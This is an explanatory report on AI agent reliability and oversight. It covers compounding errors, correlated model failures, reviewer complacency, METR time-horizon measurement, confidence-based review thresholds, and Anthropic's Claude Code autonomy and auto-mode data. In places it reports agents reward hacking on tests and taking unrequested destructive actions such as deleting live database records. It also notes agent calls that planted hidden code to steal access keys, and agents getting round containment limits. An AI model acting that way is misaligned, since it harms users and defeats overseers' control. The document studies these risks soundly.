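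### Repairs and knock-on mistakes

An agent can notice that a command failed and try another, but the p^n formula counts any mistake as a failure of the whole task. If the agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, its effective error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). With a 1% error rate per step, an agent that repairs 90% of its mistakes completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it repairs none.

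Weak models fall far short of that. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a stronger model examined Qwen3-8B's work on two sets of tool-using tasks and found that it repaired only about 19% of its faulty steps. At that rate, the success rate over 100 steps rises only from 37% to 44%. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and leading models should recover more often, but any agent can repair only the mistakes it detects.

Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of those tested without written reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier steps. The more errors they planted, the worse the model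 did at step 100. This seems to happen because models are trained to continue text consistently, so they continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Models that reason before answering largely avoided this effect. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. However, reasoning doesn't prevent an early false assumption from distorting later steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that reuse a wrong intermediate result as though it were correct, producing work that is "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong". If the refund agent looks up the wrong order, it will refund the wrong person even if it performs every later step correctly.

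*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, concludes that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It describes a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered. An owner who looked only at the average success rate would have little warning of such a collapse.

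Checking every step can make even very long tasks reliable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs that takes just over a million moves with 20 disks. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a model and drew answers until one led every other by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p, then in their worst case, with a single rival answer, the right one wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). At p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote picks the wrong answer about once in 96 million steps, so a million-step task succeeds about 99% of the time. Without voting, its chance of success would be practically zero.

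*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents a 196-step chain of tool calls as further evidence that p^n is too pessimistic. The calls compute MD5, a digital fingerprint that a single wrong bit would ruin. But a long success doesn't refute the formula, because p, the per-step success rate, could have been high. An agent that is right 99.65% of the time per step will complete 196 steps in about half its attempts.

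The million-step result also depended on conditions that office work rarely meets. Each move had one right answer, the researchers knew how to divide the task, and no wrong answer was more common than the right one. If most copies of a model misread the refund policy in the same way, a vote among them will produce the wrong answer.

### Many copies of one model

Copies of a model often make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents running on the same model bet on the answers to 50 questions. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, according to the standard formula N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. The group scored 67.6%, no better than one agent alone.

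Using different models helps only partly. In the same experiments, errors from different models had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which models from different companies chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

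Automatic checks are weaker when the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent. In the 100-step example, suppose the checker is another copy of the agent's model and catches only 20% of faulty blocks because it misunderstands the task in the same way. The risk of an uncaught error then falls from 63% to 55%, rather than to 18%. A checker that works differently is more useful. *The Horizon Gap* reports an experiment in which three different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as three copies of one monitor, using the same amount of computation.

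Sharing a model also makes agents more likely to fail together. If 1,000 shops use separate agents that each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a new refund rule, about ten will get it wrong. If all 1,000 agents run on one model, there may be a 1% chance that every shop gets it wrong on the same day. The expected number of errors is the same, but customers can't avoid the error by switching shops. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that people who apply to several organisations likewise get little protection from trying another one when the decision-makers share their errors. However, a failure across all the shops is easier to notice than ten scattered ones.

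### Checks that come too late, and people who stop checking

A check after every 10 steps is useful only if someone can still repair the errors it reveals. If the refund agent emails a customer's address to a stranger at step 4, even a perfect check at step 10 comes too late to undo it. So the timing of a check can matter more than its accuracy. A shop can review reversible payments at the end of the day, but it has to review a sensitive email before the agent sends it.

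Most of these calculations also assume that a reviewer catches a fixed share of mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt this in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch for failures and take over. But people are poor at watching for rare events, a loss of attention that researchers call automation complacency, and they lose skills they no longer practise. A more reliable machine therefore leaves its operator less prepared to take over when it fails.

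Complacency can cancel much of the benefit of a better agent. Suppose an upgrade cuts the refund agent's error rate from 1% to 0.1%, and the employee, who now sees few mistakes, catches 20% of them instead of 80%. Uncaught errors fall from 0.2% of cases to 0.08%, a 2.5-fold improvement compared with the agent's tenfold one. If the employee used to catch 99% of errors and now catches half, uncaught errors rise from 0.01% of cases to 0.05% despite the upgrade. The shop may also respond to the agent's good record by raising the payment limit, which increases the harm each uncaught error can do.

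Even a diligent reviewer may have too much to read. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's study of its own staff. Reading everything their agents wrote in a week would take a marketing employee about 12 hours and a finance employee 43. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. Engineers can run tests or ask for summaries instead of reading every word, but they still have to choose what to look at. One engineer complained that the agents presented trivial and serious requests as equally urgent, which makes choosing harder.

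### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that developers should stop short of full autonomy. They arrange systems on a scale from programs that only display a model's output to agents that write and run new code, then consider how more autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some effects are mixed. For example, more autonomy can save time, but it can also create errors that take time to fix. For privacy, safety and security, they find that more autonomy only increases the risk.

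Their argument starts with the inaccuracy that agents inherit from the underlying models. Errors cascade when one action leads to another, and the more control people give up, the fewer chances they have to stop the cascade. Actions that look safe individually may also be harmful in combination. At the highest level of autonomy, an agent that can write and run any code could get around the limits meant to contain it. They conclude that full autonomy isn't worth the risk because they see no clear benefit that a partly autonomous agent couldn't provide.

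One of their examples is an agent connected to a bank account so that it can shop for its owner, which could also empty the account. Their evidence comes from product descriptions, surveys and earlier research, not measured losses, so it supports the claim that more autonomy can make errors more costly better than it supports any estimate of how much more. The arithmetic of compounding also supports the claim, provided that everything else stays the same. In practice, people can change other things along with autonomy, and the most serious objections to the argument are based on this.

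Limited permissions can keep the stakes low however much autonomy an agent has. Suppose the shop's payment system blocks any refund above $100 and caps total refunds at $1,000 a day. The agent can then work unsupervised and still refund no more than $1,000 a day, whatever mistakes it makes. This works because the limits are in the payment system, where the agent can't change them.

How well this answers Mitchell and colleagues depends on what they mean by full autonomy. In their text, they define it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table requires only that the model create and run new code. Under the table's definition, a coding agent in a closed-off copy of a project is fully autonomous, yet the worst it can do is usually waste time, so a ban on such agents seems hard to justify. Under the text's stricter definition, that agent isn't fully autonomous,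 because the closed-off copy is a constraint. The argument for a ban then looks much stronger, but it applies to far fewer systems.

Permissions also have gaps. The payment limit doesn't restrict the email tool, and an agent allowed both to read customer records and to send email can leak the records without exceeding either permission. Mitchell and colleagues describe this danger of combined actions. Tighter permissions would remove it, but the agent needs to read records and send email to handle refunds.

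Another objection is that human control may add little safety if it means approving every step. An employee with half an hour for 300 approvals has six seconds for each, but would have three minutes for each if only ten payments needed approval. A reviewer who sees one step at a time can also miss the real error, because a payment to the wrong customer looks fine to someone who never sees how the agent chose the order. *The Horizon Gap* adds that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of an agent meant to run unattended.

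Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, test a more selective approach. One model answers questions about financial reports and another scores the answers. Experts' judgements of a sample determine how high a score must be for an answer to go out without review. As the sample grew, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24%. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, well within the 5% error limit. Simpler rules for releasing high-scoring answers either exceeded the limit or released almost nothing.

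This supports reviewing only part of the agent's work, but it hardly supports full autonomy, since people still handled three-quarters of the questions. The limit also counts every error equally. A 1.2% error rate may be fine for $40 refunds but unacceptable for medical records, so the shop would need stricter limits where errors could do severe or irreversible harm.

Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep some control, including the ability to refuse, but they don't demand approval of every step. Requiring approval for a few irreversible actions would fit that well. Their historical example shows that people also need a second source of information to know when to refuse. In 1980, computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People identified the false alarm by comparing different warning systems, and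 someone who saw only the faulty screen would have had little reason to doubt it.

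## What controlled tests show about agents' reliability

To measure how often agents fail, researchers give them tasks in an isolated computer environment and score the results. In these tests, agents have finished some coding jobs that would take a skilled person weeks, but they still fail at some that would take an hour. Two agents with the same average score can need very different amounts of supervision.

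### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks in its test suite as fast as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Like the agent, these people are new to each project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

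The agent then attempts each task six times, with limits on time and how much text it can process. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers examine suspicious ones for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length. If t is the time a person needs and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

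success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives 50%. It gives 80% where (t/h)^β = 1/4, which is a quarter of h if β = 1 and about a tenth of h if β = 0.6. Claude Opus 4.6, with its 50% horizon of 12 hours, is close to the second case. The same curve predicts that it would complete one in five tasks of 120 hours, but the suite has too few long tasks to check this.

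### The latest figures and the trend

At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had measured, first estimated at 289 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the estimate to 320 minutes, with a range from just under 3 hours to just over 12.

Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, more than doubled that figure to 12 hours, but its range was far wider, from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The suite has few very long tasks, and many of their human times are guesses. Of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents fail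 too few of its tasks for it to measure their limit. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Models released since then have probably gone beyond what this suite can measure.

In April METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a newer test in which agents completed coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. As with Bun, an existing program defined the right answer.

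In November, METR published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

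The trend is better established than any one model's horizon. METR estimated in January 2026 that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, with a range of 107 to 161, and 89 days for those released since 2024. At these rates, horizons would grow roughly 3.6, 7 and 17-fold a year, so the estimate depends heavily on the starting point. It also depends on the tasks used. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. It fell to 131 because the new suite gave lower horizon estimates for GPT-4 and higher ones for recent models such as GPT-5.

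METR also treats each task's human time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed much more. METR leaves out people's failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are, and counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would put Opus 4.6's anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

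A task's difficulty for an AI doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are almost as difficult for them as tasks taking 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, may overstate how much models improved, but this concern applies less to growth past half an hour.

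### Tests built on realistic work

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained technical problems. Tests built around other jobs have given very different results. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues collected complex projects from freelancers and had people grade the agents' work. In 2025 agents could automate less than 3% of the projects. OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and in some of those occupations AI's work beat experts' work more than half the time.

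*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) attributes this disagreement partly to each team creating its own tasks. The scoring probably matters too, since an agent can produce a document that is judged better than an expert's and still fail to deliver a whole project that a client could use. Both results are from 2025, so the 3% figure in particular is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

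A narrower test shows more about why agents fail. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a simulated online shop for computer parts, with customers, orders and support tickets. People with customer support experience wrote 150 tasks, and an LLM graded the results against detailed criteria that people had written. Even GPT-5.2, the best model in December 2025, failed about 40% of the tasks. The researchers work at Surge AI, which built the shop to test and train models, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses. Newer models should also score higher, but the individual failures are still informative.

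Weaker models misused the tools. When asked about gold- and platinum-tier customers, one searched for a customer whose ID was "gold". Mid-range models could follow a plan but often didn't change it when something unexpected happened. Three searched for graphics cards made by "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled as one word. They got no results and told the customer that the shop didn't stock the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same empty result, then searched by product name.

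The best models mostly failed to draw obvious conclusions. GPT-5 had to find tickets filed under "other" that belonged under "returns". One customer wanted a refund because a child had used their card without permission, and mentioned that the package had arrived. The request was therefore a return, but GPT-5 left the ticket under "other". Every tool call had worked, so an automatic check for failed calls would have missed the mistake.

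Somerstep and colleagues found a different weakness in Kimi-k2.5, an open model, across nearly 5,000 scenarios from nine occupations. It averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the right sequence of steps, but made only about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. Working with a simulated user improved the sequence but made individual calls less accurate. The same model wrote the scenarios and simulated the tools and the user, so its mistakes may have distorted the scores. If the pattern holds more widely, a person who reviews only an agent's plan will miss many of its errors.

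### Why average success is not reliability

Suppose a shop's refund agent handles 90% of requests correctly. It might get 90% of the types of request right every time and the rest wrong every time, or it might have a 90% chance of success with every type. In the first case, the shop can learn which types the agent gets wrong and send those to an employee, but in the second, mistakes can occur with any type.

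Repeated trials show the difference between the two agents. Pass^k, a measure from the customer-service test τ-bench, counts a task as a success only if the agent completes it in all k attempts. With eight attempts, the first agent still scores 90%, while the second scores 0.9^8, or 43%. Another measure, pass@k, usually counts a task as a success if any one of k attempts works, which is useful when someone can pick out the good attempt, as with code that has to pass a test. The second agent would score almost 100% on pass@k, which would mislead a shop that pays each refund only once.

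A consistent agent can still be wrong in the same way every time. Its mistakes do much less harm if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong and stop. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this for 16 agents that checked medical records and stated their confidence in each answer. For each agent, they calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The agents ranged from 56% to 71%, so their confidence was somewhat informative but far from dependable. The Gemini models stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases.

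More accurate agents were no better at recognising their own mistakes. The correlation between the two abilities was −0.12, close to zero. Qwen-3.7-Plus had one of the lowest accuracies, at 66.4%, but its confidence was the best indicator of whether it was right. An agent chosen for its average score may therefore give little warning when it fails.

### From a test score to a limit on autonomy

READY, the method that Chatrath and colleagues propose, turns test results into a rule about which work a person has to review. Their case study goes as follows:

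1. They define the work and what counts as success. An agent receives a patient's record and a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It must answer yes or no, or give one of two reasons why the record doesn't settle the matter. It succeeds if its answer matches the reference answer.
2. Each of the 16 agents works through 750 cases alone, and the researchers save its answers and stated confidence.
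3. On half of the cases, they look for a confidence threshold. The agent's answer stands if its confidence reaches the threshold, and otherwise goes to a clinician. They choose the threshold that needs the fewest reviews while beating the required reliability by five percentage points.
4. They fix that threshold and test it on the other half. The agent qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence range for the combined reliability, calculated at the 95% level, meets the requirement.

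If a share c of answers goes out without review and a share a of those are right, and reviewers get a share r of the remaining cases right, the combined reliability is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × r

Chatrath and colleagues assume that r, the share of reviewed cases decided correctly, is 90%. Claude Sonnet 5 sent 29.6% of cases for review and got about 84% of the rest right, so its combined reliability was 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.9, or about 86%. The table gives results for five of the agents, with a requirement of 76%.

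| Model | Right answers alone | Cases sent for review | Combined reliability (lower bound) | Reviewer accuracy needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% (82.6%) | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% (79.7%) | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% (76.4%) | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% (72.5%) | Does not qualify |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% (90.0%) | 76.0% |

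Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human work because its confidence was less informative. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, and none of them gave a usable threshold short of reviewing everything. GLM-5.2 appeared to meet the requirement with very little review, but 375 cases were too few to rule out luck. A rule usually looks better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones. With the five-point margin in step 3, 95% of the rules tested at various requirements went on to qualify, compared with only 46% without it.

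An accuracy requirement of 76% is low, since nearly one audit in four could be wrong. At 85%, every agent had to send more than 90% of its cases for review. That result depends partly on how accurate the reviewers are assumed to be, because if they can't exceed 90%, neither can the combined system. Even so, agents would have little autonomy at the standard a hospital would probably want.

The reviewers' accuracy is the weakest part of the calculation because nobody measured it. Reviewers also receive the cases the agent was least confident about, which are likely to be harder. GPT-5.6-Luna would no longer qualify if reviewers were right 88% of the time, and complacency could easily lower their accuracy by two percentage points.

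The method is also easiest to apply when an agent only reads and reports. Chatrath and colleagues could try many thresholds on the same saved answers because the review came after the agent had finished. When a person has to step in earlier, as with sensitive emails, the agent's later actions change, so each rule for stepping in needs its own test runs. The researchers describe how to do this but don't try it. They also say an organisation must repeat the test after any material change to the agent, its tools or the cases it handles, so a company that switches to each new model as it comes out would have to keep retesting.

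### How much evidence a release rule needs

READY sets a requirement for the whole system, so good reviewers can compensate for a careless agent. Cho and Sun tested a rule on financial questions that instead limits errors among the answers nobody reviews. The scoring model also gives feedback, which the answering model can use to revise its answer, for up to ten rounds. Across the main set of questions, accuracy rose from 54% in the first round to 89% in the tenth. That was still too many errors for a 5% limit, so people had to review some answers.

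Each candidate rule combines a minimum score with a maximum number of rounds, which gives 30 candidates in this study. Experts mark a sample of the answers that the rules would release. For each rule, the method calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were 5%, and approves the rule if that probability is very small. With no errors in n answers, the probability is 0.95^n, which falls below 10% after 45 answers. Testing 30 rules makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by chance, so the method applies a stricter standard to each. This keeps the probability of approving any rule that exceeds the 5% limit to at most 10%. The method then uses the approved rule that releases the most answers, or sends every question to an expert if no rule is approved.

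By the same arithmetic, a shop that wants to be 90% confident that its agent mishandles fewer than 1% of refunds would have to check 230 randomly chosen refunds and find no mistakes. For a limit of 0.1%, it would have to check 2,302.

Real agents make some mistakes, which raises these numbers. With 1,000 expert evaluations, the method approved no rule in 27 of 30 trials. With 5,000, it chose the same rule in 29 of 30 trials. That rule released an answer only if it got a perfect score within ten rounds. On harder questions, only 1.5% of the answers this rule released were wrong, but 800 evaluations were never enough to approve it under the 5% limit. In Cho and Sun's simulations, the number of evaluations needed rose from 600 to 16,300 when the gap between the error rate and the limit shrank from five percentage points to one. An agent that is only slightly better than required may therefore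 be good enough to use, but the evaluations needed to approve it may be too expensive.

### What tests leave out

Researchers tend to choose tasks they can grade. Cho and Sun dropped 377 questions because they couldn't reliably determine the right answers, and they used corrected benchmark answers in place of live experts. Both choices make sense in research, but a company's accountants would have to deal with those 377 questions too. METR also uses tasks that software can score. In earlier work, it found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole instead of by an automatic check, which can pass a program that is too untidy to maintain.

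Test instructions are also unusually complete. METR designs its tasks so that someone with no background knowledge can do them, whereas an employee usually relies on old conversations and unwritten habits. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam derives the METR-based horizons from other test scores, and the companies may define success differently from METR. Still, only a very large error would remove a gap of that size.

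Tests can also make agents look worse than they would be at work. Ritchie and colleagues had the models complete every task alone, but a real support agent could pass a puzzling ticket to a coworker. A company can restrict an agent to the tasks it does well and give it notes about how the company works.

Mistakes in a test have no real consequences, except in the few cases in 2026 when test agents reached real companies' systems. Success rates also count every error equally. READY allows an organisation to set a separate limit on severe errors, but the case study doesn't use one. Testing whether an agent meets such a limit would be difficult, because the worst errors may be too rare to appear in 750 cases. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 cases on average, a test of that size has a 47% chance of missing it.

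## What usage data show about autonomy and risk

Usage data add to controlled tests of agents' abilities by showing what people let agents do in practice. AI companies record how long their agents run, which tools they call and how often a user steps in. During 2026 several companies published figures from these records, mostly about coding agents. People are giving those agents larger tasks and individually approving fewer of their actions, most of which seem to have low stakes. The records contain much less information about how often agents make mistakes or what the consequences are.

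The most detailed study is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026. It uses data from Claude Code and from agents that other companies build on Claude through its API, the interface that lets their software send requests to the model. The researchers could follow each Claude Code session from start to finish because Claude Code is Anthropic's own product. For the other companies' agents, they could examine single tool calls but couldn't link them into whole tasks.

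### How long agents work between human inputs

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this figure stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes.

Nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable, so by this measure the growth in autonomy came from a tiny share of turns. Anthropic points out that new users may hide a wider change, because they tend to give the agent less freedom and the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. The new users could also explain why the longest turns became shorter again, as could people returning from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

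Turn length is also a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and subagents working in parallel shorten a turn without reducing how much the agent does without human help. A long turn may contain little work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from customers of a company that sells software for tracking programming teams. It describes one agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated checks to finish, and another that started up every ten minutes to look for something and produced nothing.

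In Jellyfish Research's data, which run to late April 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length was 94 minutes. That is twice Anthropic's January figure, but it is weak evidence that the longest turns doubled again, because the Jellyfish data cover different customers and include idle time. The median turn was one minute, the shortest length the method can record.

In 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones, people were actively involved for less than a third of the time. Some of that difference arises because involvement is measured as a share of the turn, so a minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but only about 1% of a 94-minute one.

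### From approving actions to monitoring them

At the time of the February study, Claude Code required users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

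People who give the agent more freedom also interrupt it more, and both follow from a change in how they supervise it. If Claude Code is about to edit the wrong file, a programmer who approves every action can refuse the edit without interrupting the agent, while one who uses auto-approval has to notice the edit and stop the agent. Interruptions can therefore rise even if the agent makes no more mistakes and the user pays no more attention.

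Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but the evidence is modest. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or correct something. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step personally. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. The records don't show whether they were watching during the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt.

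The comparison also mixes changes in people's habits with differences between people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been comfortable with auto-approval from the start. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

Among agents that other companies built, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is less practical when a task has hundreds of them, but such tasks also give an agent the most chances to go wrong.

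More experienced users don't always delegate more. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), a report on usage in February 2026, found that people who had used Claude's chat product for at least six months were less likely than newer users to hand over a task with a single instruction, and more likely to refine the result over several rounds. The contrast with coding may arise because a programmer can run tests on code that an agent wrote unsupervised, while someone who asks for a business plan has to read it. Long-standing chat users are also a self-selected group, which could account for some of the difference.

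Claude Code limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request, and in 12% it requested passwords or other access it needed to continue. Only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Asking which approach to take does little to prevent the agent from later deleting the wrong folder without asking. The study doesn't establish whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

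### When Anthropic stopped asking for approval by default

Users probably approved many of Claude Code's requests mostly out of habit. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the actions may have been fine. By August the rate was 97%, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026), yet users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them. They seem to have read the plans much more carefully than the individual commands.

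Users had also found ways to avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. By June, about half of the active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program also lets it run one that deletes files.

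In mid-August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*; Hall, 2026, *PSA*). In this mode, an AI classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look dangerous, and the user no longer approves actions one by one. Because many users will keep the default, the share of sessions without manual approval is no longer a good measure of trust.

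Wallstreetcn describes the experiment that Anthropic used to justify the change. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks, and partway through each session the software replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command that had no effect if approved. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests.

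The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so human review added almost nothing to the automatic check. But they were working in a test environment, and people whose own projects were at risk would probably read more carefully. The result also covers only one kind of mistake, a visibly dangerous command. An automatic check may do much worse with a command that looks ordinary but acts on the wrong customer's account.

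Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated the severity of each harmful action from 0 to 10, where deleting records from a live database scored 7. Actions rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't clearly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could account for some of the gap. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the rate across all sessions must be far lower. Still, this comparison comes closer to measuring harm than any of the February figures.

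These results support matching the checks on an action to its stakes instead of asking a person to approve every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this approach, but would relax approval only for agents that have demonstrated their reliability.

### The case for a deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from the February data that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One reason is that the longest turns grew steadily. If better models were the only cause, the length of these turns should have jumped with each new release. Users may have been gradually discovering what existing models could already do.

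Later data fit that reading fairly well. Jellyfish Research credits a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, with lengthening the longest runs. The model's 99.9th-percentile run exceeded 150 minutes soon after people began using it, but settled near 90 minutes by late April, within the 70 to 100 minutes typical of the older Opus 4.6. Users seem to have experimented with the new model and then returned to roughly their old habits.

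Anthropic's other evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This shows that people can intervene less and still get better results. But the models improved during those months, so staff may have given the agent more autonomy as fast as it became able to use it. In that case, the gap between the autonomy it could handle and the autonomy it was given would not have grown.

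The study also contrasts the 42-minute turns with Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours, though Anthropic warns that the two aren't directly comparable. An agent might do five hours of human work in half an hour, so a 42-minute turn could already be using all the autonomy the model can handle. Few businesses would let an agent work alone at the 50% failure rate behind the five-hour figure.

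A turn may be short because the task is short, as when someone asks Claude Code to rename a variable. To show that an overhang exists, researchers would have to give similar users different amounts of autonomy on similar tasks and compare the errors. The permission experiment does this for one decision. It suggests that coding agents could work with fewer human approvals than they had, provided that an automatic check replaces them. There is no comparable evidence for refunds, contracts or medical records, where people may have good reasons to limit agents' autonomy.

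### Risk scores and irreversible actions

For the study's risk analysis, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API. Claude read each call with the surrounding instructions and conversation, then scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant it was operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

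The risk score is really a score for stakes, because it covers how bad a mistake would be and not how likely one is. Most groups scored low, and few combined high stakes with high autonomy. Here are some of the exceptions and near-exceptions that Anthropic published:

| What the agent was doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting hidden code to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
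| Putting fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
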